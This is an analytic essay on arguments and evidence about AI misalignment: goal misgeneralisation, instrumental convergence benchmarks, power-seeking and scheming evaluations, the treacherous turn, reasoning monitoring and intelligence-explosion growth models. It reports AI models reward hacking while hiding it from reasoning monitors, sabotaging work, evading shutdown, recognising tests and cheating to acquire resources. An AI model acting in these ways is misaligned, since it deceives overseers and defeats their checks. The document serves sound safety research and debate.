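Goal misspecification occurs when developers reward something other than what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* describes an experiment in which researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The robot learned to turn the red brick upside down instead of stacking it. Human judgement can be a faulty measure too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback from people made AI systems better at convincing them that answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

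Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that earns high rewards in training but leads to different behaviour from the intended goal in other settings. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is an example. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, in levels with many chests and few keys. When they gave it many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find this disturbing, because a system that comes to value useful means for their own sake might come to value power in the same way.

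*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an agent can misgeneralise even when its goal is perfectly specified, and that either misspecification or misgeneralisation is enough to produce a misaligned agent. More varied training sometimes helps. Moving the coin in about 2% of CoinRun's training levels fixed the problem. But in a maze game where the agent was supposed to find cheese, some agents still headed for the cheese's usual corner after researchers had varied its position in training.

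### The analogy with human evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares expect much larger failures in a superintelligence, and their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it did not give people an overriding desire to do so. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement to their book, they explain this with squirrels. A squirrel that understood winter and reproduction could store nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, but that would take a sophisticated brain. An instinct to hoard nuts was much easier for evolution to produce. Humans likewise acquired a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to nourishing food until they invented junk food.

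They think training works in a similar way, by strengthening whatever most easily improves behaviour. In another supplement to the book, they write that an AI that reliably paints a barn red may like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. These motives all produce a red barn in training, but could produce very different results once the AI had more options. Soares said on Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them grew large as technology improved.

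The analogy is good evidence that a selection process can produce minds whose goals differ from what it selects for. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens or how badly it ends, because humans are the only species that has transformed its surroundings to this extent. Unlike evolution, developers can also test a system in situations they expect it to face later, change its training when they dislike the result, and tell it in words what they want. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor instead of a theory that data could refute.

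### Giving an AI its goal in words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents avoid much of the problem. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to make plans, and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Its user can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" instead of designing a reward for stacking bricks. The model can infer that turning a brick over does not count as stacking it, and that spare keys are useless when there are no more chests to open. People can also read the agent's plans and stop the dangerous ones.

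To show how much this might matter, they start from Carlsmith's estimate of about a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, given that someone builds AI with general abilities. They reduce three of the four probabilities behind that estimate and get 0.05% with large reductions or 1.9% with smaller ones. The reductions are their own judgements, so the calculation shows only how far the estimate would fall if those judgements were right.

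The argument moves the problem of final goals from the agent to the language model inside it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that even if the model had goals of its own, it would not know how to use its answers to pursue them, because nobody tells it that those answers control an agent. This described many systems reasonably well in 2023. Developers now train models directly to act as agents, often by rewarding them for completing tasks, so misspecification and misgeneralisation are problems again.

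### How large an error would have to be

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but thinks nobody has shown that training is likely to produce errors large enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would hardly threaten humanity. For a catastrophe, the system would have to place far too little value on people keeping control of their future, or so much value on something else that enough of it would outweigh the loss of that control.

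Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that a system with this much understanding would not need to be given its goals as crude instructions. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that an AI might recognise what its designers really want and still follow the objective they gave it. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence of what it understands, but weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would do.

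Whether a small error stays small also depends on how the system's values add up. Suppose an AI gives human welfare a value of 100 and each paperclip a value of 0.001. If it can make at most 1,000 paperclips, they are worth 1, and the AI would not harm people to get them. If it can make a million, they are worth 1,000, and it would sacrifice human welfare if the two conflicted. But if paperclips stop adding value once their total reaches 10, people are safe from this error however capable the AI becomes. Soares's junk-food example supports the case where value keeps adding up, while Thorstad could point out that most people's desires for particular things level off.

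### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Thorstad denies that ordinary training errors are likely to be catastrophic, and expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as models become more capable and their training broader. Researchers can test part of this by comparing successive models in situations unlike their training. If serious errors became rarer, even when the models had more power and more to gain, his view would be more plausible. If errors became rarer in familiar situations but more harmful in new ones, Yudkowsky and Soares would have the better case.

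Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good behaviour in ordinary situations reveals little about a system's motives, since a system that wanted to help and one that wanted approval would both behave well there. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they recommend looking at edge cases, where the two would act differently, and they consider the existing cases worrying. A useful test would give a model a chance to win approval by harming the user, with no sign that anyone would find out about the harm. Consistent refusals would be evidence against the approval motive, unless the model had recognised the test. If researchers could identify a model's motives from its internal workings, they would not have to rely on its behaviour, but they would still need to show that those motives would persist in a much more capable system.

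## Testing the predictions on existing AI systems

Researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence, but a theory about superintelligence usually implies something about weaker systems too. They can work out what the theory predicts for an existing model, test that prediction, and then ask whether the result would still hold in a far more capable system.

If survival helps with almost any goal, a model that has a goal and expects its developer to replace it should sometimes try to prevent this. If models never did, the theory might be wrong, or the models might have had no lasting goals or not understood that they were about to be replaced. One negative result can't show which explanation is right, so researchers test the theory's assumptions one at a time. Most of their experiments concern the assumptions that capable systems have consistent preferences and that they pursue instrumental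 goals.

### Whether preferences become more consistent

The coherence theorems do not establish that a capable system will act like an expected-utility maximiser, so the prediction has to be tested. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models choices between outcomes in many scenarios. They tested whether a single utility function could account for each model's choices, and whether the model valued gambles at their expected utility.

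Even random choices can look consistent. Three outcomes make three pairs, so there are eight possible patterns of choice, and only two of them are cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would therefore produce cycles in 25% of sets of three outcomes, and a consistent model should produce far fewer.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' preferences were fairly coherent, and more coherent in more capable models, as Omohundro and Yudkowsky would have predicted. However, the experiment measured the models' stated preferences, and a model could learn from its training text which outcomes people usually prefer. A larger model would learn this more accurately and so give more consistent answers, without wanting any of the outcomes. The finding would support predictions about an agent only if the same preferences also predicted what the model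 does when it has a task to complete and something to gain.

### Whether errors are systematic

*Utility Engineering* concerns choices with no right answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports experiments on tasks where models can be wrong, and splits their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half averages 100, so it has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have an average squared error of 100, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction. The share of error that comes from variance, which the paper calls error-incoherence, is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

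A misaligned agent that steadily pursued the wrong goal would make errors of the first kind. Errors of the second kind would look more like industrial accidents. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, an idea he called the hot mess theory of intelligence.

The results partly support him. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent. In a purpose-built artificial environment, variance became the main source of error as models grew.

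This finding is compatible with the one in *Utility Engineering*, although they seem to contradict each other, because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is due to variance. If a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, and a larger one has 10 of each, that share rises from 20% to 50% even though the larger model's answers vary less.

*The Hot Mess of AI* gives forecasters good reason to expect many failures of near-term systems to be erratic. It gives weaker reason to expect this of a superintelligence, which could not outperform people at long projects if it kept losing track of what it was doing. Over many decisions, a small bias can also matter more than a large variance. Suppose each decision has a systematic error of 1, always in the same direction, and a random error of typically 10. If the errors add up and the random ones are independent, the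 total systematic and random errors are both about 100 after 100 decisions. After 10,000 decisions, the systematic error is 10,000 and the random error is only about 1,000.

### Whether models pursue instrumental goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. A second model checks whether each response contains this kind of reasoning.

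*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally earned rewards when a program confirmed that its answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and coding were correct. It showed instrumental reasoning on 25% of tasks after the first stage and 38% after the second. The share reached 46% early in the third stage, then fell to 12% by the end.

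Between the first-stage model and the finished one, instrumental reasoning disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on 3 others. If each of these 16 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the decline is probably real. In a larger version of the model, the rate of instrumental reasoning also fell, from 36% to 22%.

The percentages themselves are less reliable. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge the same responses, the two judges agreed on only 69% of them on average, and on 55% at the peak. Responses also had a maximum length, so a model that had learned to reason for longer may have run out of space before proposing anything. A model training on short problems also has little to gain from surviving or acquiring resources, so the decline is weak evidence about training on projects that last for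 weeks.

Other researchers observe what models do instead of judging what they write. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm (2026) put seven leading models in charge of a simulated Linux system and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including self-preservation and acquiring unneeded resources. Across 2,800 tasks, each model's estimated rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%. When Azarm told models to seek power, the benchmark detected the power-seeking every time. This shows that the benchmark can detect open power-seeking, but not that it would detect power-seeking that a model tried to hide.

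If the tasks were divided evenly, each model performed 400. A model that never misbehaved in 400 independent tasks could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as about 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a system that performs millions of tasks a day would misbehave thousands of times a day.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, came closer to testing the theory itself. They gave ten models tasks in which breaking an instruction could be useful, and varied how useful it was, whether there was an honest way to finish, and whether anyone seemed to be watching. The theory predicts that models will break instructions more often when doing so helps more. In 1,680 runs the behaviour was rare, though most of the models showed it at least once. Two Gemini models accounted for 66% of the cases, and three tasks for 85%. This variation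 between models suggests that training matters a great deal, which fits Thorstad's objection to treating an agent's goals as random.

A Google DeepMind study, *Gram* (2026), found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 simulated scenarios that gave them a reason to sabotage their work. It attributed many of these cases to "overeagerness", in which a model takes a role or task too far. A commenter on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* pointed out that removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" from the instructions reduced the sabotage. A model that misbehaves because its instructions suggest the role of a villain may be dangerous, but it is not reasoning from a final goal to the means of achieving it.

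One way round this difficulty is to look for inconsistency instead of bad behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for detecting self-preservation from logical contradictions in a model's decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing an outdated system but recommend against it when the model itself is the outdated system, and asking it whether it wants to survive would not reveal this inconsistency.

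Events outside planned tests have been less reassuring. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point to groups of AI agents that worked together in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. These incidents show that agents can seek resources without a researcher prompting them to. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody has counted how many times similar agents had the opportunity and did not take it.

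### How much a passed test shows

Most of these tests end with a model behaving well most of the time. How reassuring this is depends on how often a dangerous model would also behave well, and Bayes' theorem turns that dependence into a number. If *p* is the probability that a system is dangerous before the test, *s* the chance that a safe system passes and *d* the chance that a dangerous one passes, then

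P(dangerous | pass) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × s)

For illustration, let *p* be 0.30 and *s* be 0.99. If dangerous systems pass 30% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to 0.09/0.783, or about 0.11. If they pass 90% of the time, it lowers the probability only to 0.27/0.963, or about 0.28.

| Chance that a dangerous system passes | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
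|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A failure can therefore be strong evidence even when a pass is weak. But this is true only if safe systems almost never fail, and the overeager models in *Gram* suggest that some do. If safe systems failed 5% of the time and dangerous ones 10%, a failure would raise the probability that a system is dangerous only to 0.46.

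Repeating the test does not necessarily help. Ten independent passes would lower the probability that a system is dangerous from 0.30 to about 0.14, even if dangerous systems passed each test 90% of the time. But if dangerous systems pass because they recognise tests, they will probably recognise all ten, and the later passes will provide almost no further evidence.

People who have seen the same results can disagree about *d*. In October 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against a real software developer. Both found it the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the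 newer models detecting the test. The newer models' good behaviour is reassuring if it came from training, but shows very little if they detected the test.

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

The legal scholar John Danaher saw the same problem in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that an unfriendly AI might behave well until it was too strong for opposition to matter. He calls the moment when its behaviour changes the treacherous turn. If so, developers could test an AI many times in a controlled environment, release it only because it seemed benevolent, and still release an unfriendly one.

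In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares this answer to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow suffering that serves no greater good, and that much suffering seems to serve none. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little to judge this, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Both replies appeal to a mind far greater than ours to reject an inference from how things seem to how they are.

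Critics say this reply creates a serious problem for sceptical theists. Someone who finds a badly injured child in the woods should obviously help, but a person who really thought any suffering might serve an unknown greater good would have no idea whether to help.

Danaher thinks the treacherous turn could create a similar problem. An AI might hide its abilities as well as its goals, so for all anyone knows, an existing system is already dangerous and is pretending to be stupid. His examples were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. People could draw two opposite conclusions from this. One is that the idea is absurd, because it resembles David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and people should go on trusting careful tests. The other is that Bostrom is right but has not gone far enough, and people should stop all AI research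 now. Danaher does not choose between them, but asks both sides to say what standard a merely possible scenario has to meet before anyone acts on it.

Someone who believes in the treacherous turn sets *d* close to 1 in the calculation. Observing good behaviour then barely changes the probability of danger, so it can hardly refute the theory.

### Replies to Danaher

A theory can be hard to refute and still be true. A bank that suspects a cashier of theft learns little from watching the cashier count money correctly in front of the manager, because a thief would also count correctly there. The comparison with Hume is misleading because the sun, unlike a thief, has no motive to behave differently when watched. To test its suspicion, the bank needs an edge case of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, where thieves and honest cashiers would behave differently.

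If a model cannot tell a test from real use, it cannot hide its goals only during tests, so passing is stronger evidence that it is aligned. Researchers can therefore learn more by making tests harder to recognise. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Google's honeypot tests, which use real code from the company's own alignment research. The task itself gives the model a chance to interfere with safeguards, which an aligned model would have no reason to take. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for sabotage of safety research and separately measured how well they could tell a test from real use.

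The theory also makes testable predictions about weaker systems. To deceive people successfully, a system needs lasting goals, an understanding of its situation and the ability to plan well. Watson had none of these, which is a good reason to dismiss Danaher's example without dismissing the treacherous turn. Systems that acquired these abilities gradually would probably make some clumsy attempts at deception first. If models became much more capable over many years and nobody ever caught one acting against its instructions to protect a goal, the theory would lose support. Bostrom suggests a reason to give this test less weight, which is that an AI might quickly hide the fact that it had thought of deceiving people, leaving only a brief period in which anyone could notice.

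Believers in the treacherous turn must also accept that a model's good behaviour is no reason to become more worried, unless dangerous systems are more likely than safe ones to pass. In the table, a pass never raises the probability of danger. If good behaviour leaves that probability at 0.30, the figure has to rest on the arguments about goals and training, and the treacherous turn adds no support to those. Probably the best answer to Danaher's question about standards is that a possible scenario justifies action only if someone can give separate reasons for thinking it likely.

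### Reading a model's reasoning

Testers can also try to distinguish safe from dangerous systems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because a model that planned to deceive them might write the plan down. In October 2026, Google published evidence that training can make this method much less reliable.

The evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without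 that pressure, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning.

If those features are a good measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned in its reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was hacking slightly less.

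*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the released model, Argon, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The paper gives a small run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy makes Argon's passing these tests more informative, because it removes one known way for a model to learn to hide its intentions. Ajeya Cotra is more doubtful about such results in general. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to take control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks.

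### Models that are safe because they are limited

A developer can also argue that a model is safe because it could not do much harm even if it had bad goals. This argument avoids part of Danaher's problem because it does not depend on knowing the model's goals, but it does depend on the model not hiding its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore first claims, in its misalignment section, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It later claims that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

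METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

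METR's conclusion is reassuring about those models but almost useless for predicting a superintelligence, which by definition does not have their limits. It may not remain true of ordinary models for long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. That month, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

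### Extrapolating to more capable systems

Even a perfect test would only show that the tested system was safe. Suppose a pass lowers the probability that today's model is dangerous from 0.30 to 0.11. Suppose also, for illustration, that a safe model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous successor, and that a dangerous model always has one. The probability that the successor is dangerous is then 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.2, or about 0.29, compared with 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2, or 0.44, without the test. The pass lowers the estimated risk from the successor, but the successor is still more than twice as likely to be dangerous as the model that passed.

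The 20% is the most important number here, and researchers cannot determine it by testing a single model. They can learn something about it by comparing models of different sizes, as Mazeika and colleagues did, but a trend can change direction. When OLMo-3 was trained by rewarding correct answers, its rate of instrumental reasoning rose to a peak, then fell below where it had started. A forecaster who had stopped measuring at the peak would have concluded that this training makes instrumental reasoning more common. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and lists this as a limitation of its own argument.

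A trend can also have several explanations that lead to different predictions. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini 3.1 produced more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 3.0 or 2.5. The newer model may be better at noticing opportunities to scheme, in which case a superintelligence would notice every opportunity but might still take none. Or it may be less well aligned, in which case each new model would be more dangerous than the last.

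Extrapolation is most convincing when researchers know why a result occurs and have reason to expect the cause to persist. If models seek resources only when their instructions contain certain phrases, better training could remove the behaviour, and it would not necessarily increase with capability. If the behaviour instead comes from reasoning that resources help complete a task, more capable models should show it more reliably, including in situations they were not trained for. Researchers can test these explanations against each other before anyone builds a superintelligence, for example by predicting how often the next model will seek resources when the phrases are absent but the resources are useful, and then measuring how often it does.

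## Modelling how fast capability would grow

How long a test result stays useful depends on how soon much more capable systems replace the one that researchers tested. If each generation takes a year to build, researchers have time to study it, but if AI systems did the research themselves, several generations might pass in that year. Forecasters estimate how fast capability would grow using models from growth economics, which describe how research effort turns into better technology.

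### The growth equation

Many of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software (how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of performance), L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms, which raise A, cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

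The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which made models better but is a discovery developers can make only once.

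While people do the research, growth slows unless companies keep hiring, because A^(−β) shrinks as A rises. Suppose instead that AI systems can do everything human researchers do, and a company has a fixed number of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β.

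Forecasters usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the research input produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency and so 1.2 doublings of the AI workforce, which is more than enough for the next doubling of research input. If r is 0.8, each doubling produces less than the next one requires, and growth slows. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not establish that r is above 1.

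### Ten doublings

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 1.2, then λ is 0.6, and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7%, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before.

| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
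|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3 months | 45 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 11 months | 84 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The three cases would be hard to tell apart early on, since the second doubling takes 5.6 months if r is 1.2 and 6.4 months if r is 0.8. The difference grows with each doubling, and twenty doublings take 67 months in the first case and 251 months in the last.

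If r stays at 1.2, the doubling times never add up to more than 90 months, however many doublings there are, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency by then. No real software could achieve that, so r would have to fall at some point, but the equation doesn't show when.

The equation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, the months it takes to train each new model, and any work that AI systems still cannot do, all of which would slow progress. But it also holds the number of chips fixed and assumes that better software allows more AI researchers to run, not smarter ones. Relaxing either assumption would speed progress up. Tadepalli finds the second implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

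### Estimating r from past progress

In the growth equation, if research input grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. A forecaster can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input.

Nobody knows either rate well. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. For illustration, the table below uses an assumed growth rate of 2.5-fold a year for total research input.

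| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 1.0 |
| Initial training, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.2 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.4 |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.5 |

These values of r include both a rapid slowdown and a violent acceleration.

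A better measurement of past progress would not completely solve the problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software and computing power grew together over the years these estimates cover. Some software improvements help much more with a lot of computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If a company's supply of chips stopped growing, as the equation assumes, some of the software progress might stop too, and r would be lower than the historical figure.

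The estimates also measure the cost of training a model. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends instead on the cost of running each one, and the returns to research may differ between the two.

### Earlier models of takeoff

Before anyone tried to estimate r for AI, the two best-known approaches relied on much older history. One, by the economist Robin Hanson, treated human history as a series of growth modes. By his figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Growth became about 280 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. If a third transition brought a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months.

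Hanson's method needs no theory of how AI works, which is an advantage when nobody has a good one. But it extrapolates from only two transitions, and the pattern doesn't indicate that AI would cause the next one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that human brains had hardly changed between these growth modes, so their history could not show what happens when the researchers themselves become more intelligent. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that the central question was how much a mind gains by working to improve its own thinking. His main evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew to three or four times their original size within a few million years, and he saw no sign that further natural selection was producing smaller and smaller gains. This is weak evidence about software, because natural selection does not do research, but r is meant to measure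 essentially what Yudkowsky was asking about. He and Hanson also disagreed about whether a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) replaced these analogies with a simulation of how spending on chips, improvements in hardware and software, and the share of tasks that AI could perform affect one another. Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His middle estimate was about three years.

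In 2025, researchers at Forethought focused on software. Daniel Eth and Davidson estimated r from past progress and concluded that a software-driven explosion was a real possibility once AI had fully automated AI research. Davidson and Tom Houlden then modelled how large it might be. They used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2, and let r fall as software approached its physical limits. They found about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

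These probabilities reflect the chosen ranges more than any measurement. The middle value of r was just above 1, so a modest error in it could change the predicted outcome from an explosion to a slowdown.

Software is also only one possible feedback loop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, add two more, in which AI improves chip technology and helps to produce more chips. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) covers the wider economy. In GATE, automation raises output, which pays for more chips, which allow further automation, so growth can reach double-digit rates even if software progress alone would fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues expect loops of this kind to be slower than the software loop, since people have to build factories and power stations. Economists have checked growth models mostly against economies that grow by a few per cent a year, not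 at double-digit rates.

### When experiments need more computing power

The most common objection to a software-driven explosion is that AI research needs computing power as well as ideas, because testing an idea usually means training models. A company with a million brilliant AI researchers and no spare chips might therefore make little progress.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can largely make up for missing experiments, for example because researchers choose their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, it cannot. With equal weights on research computing power K and research labour L, a standard formula for total research output is

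F = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose K and L both start at 1, and AI then multiplies labour by 1,000 while computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Research output, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2 | 266 times |

At σ = 0.5, even an infinite amount of labour would only double research output.

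Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the companies could easily use computing power in place of researchers, they should have shifted strongly towards it. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

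Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version of the model, which counted nearly full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power. The largest AI systems had grown so much that each such experiment needed far more computing power in 2024 than in 2014, and its cost had risen faster than wages. With this change, the estimate for σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

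The two results lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only r > 1, as before. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of human researchers could have produced an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both come from just 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same year, in which experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development and final training runs used 10%. The exact share would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody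 has shown that it did.

In a middle case, σ = 1, labour always contributes a fixed share of research output. An explosion then requires r times that share to exceed 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a share of about 0.7 for cognitive labour in research generally, based on what American organisations spend on it. With r = 1.2, this gives 0.84, so growth slows down. The ten doublings that took 45 months would then take about 78.

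Researchers may also find ways to use less computing power, such as predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, running each experiment more efficiently, or turning to kinds of research that need few experiments. A forecaster who relies on σ estimated from past data assumes that AI researchers would be no better at saving computing power than human researchers were.

### When some tasks remain slow

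Experiments are only one possible bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) shows that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and deciding what to build takes the other half. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast.

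In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad gives bottlenecks as one of several reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. He argues that a process with many essential parts can improve only as fast as its slowest-improving part. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He notes that performance often rises slowly compared with the computing power behind it, and concludes that people who predict an explosion have not given strong enough evidence to overcome these objections.

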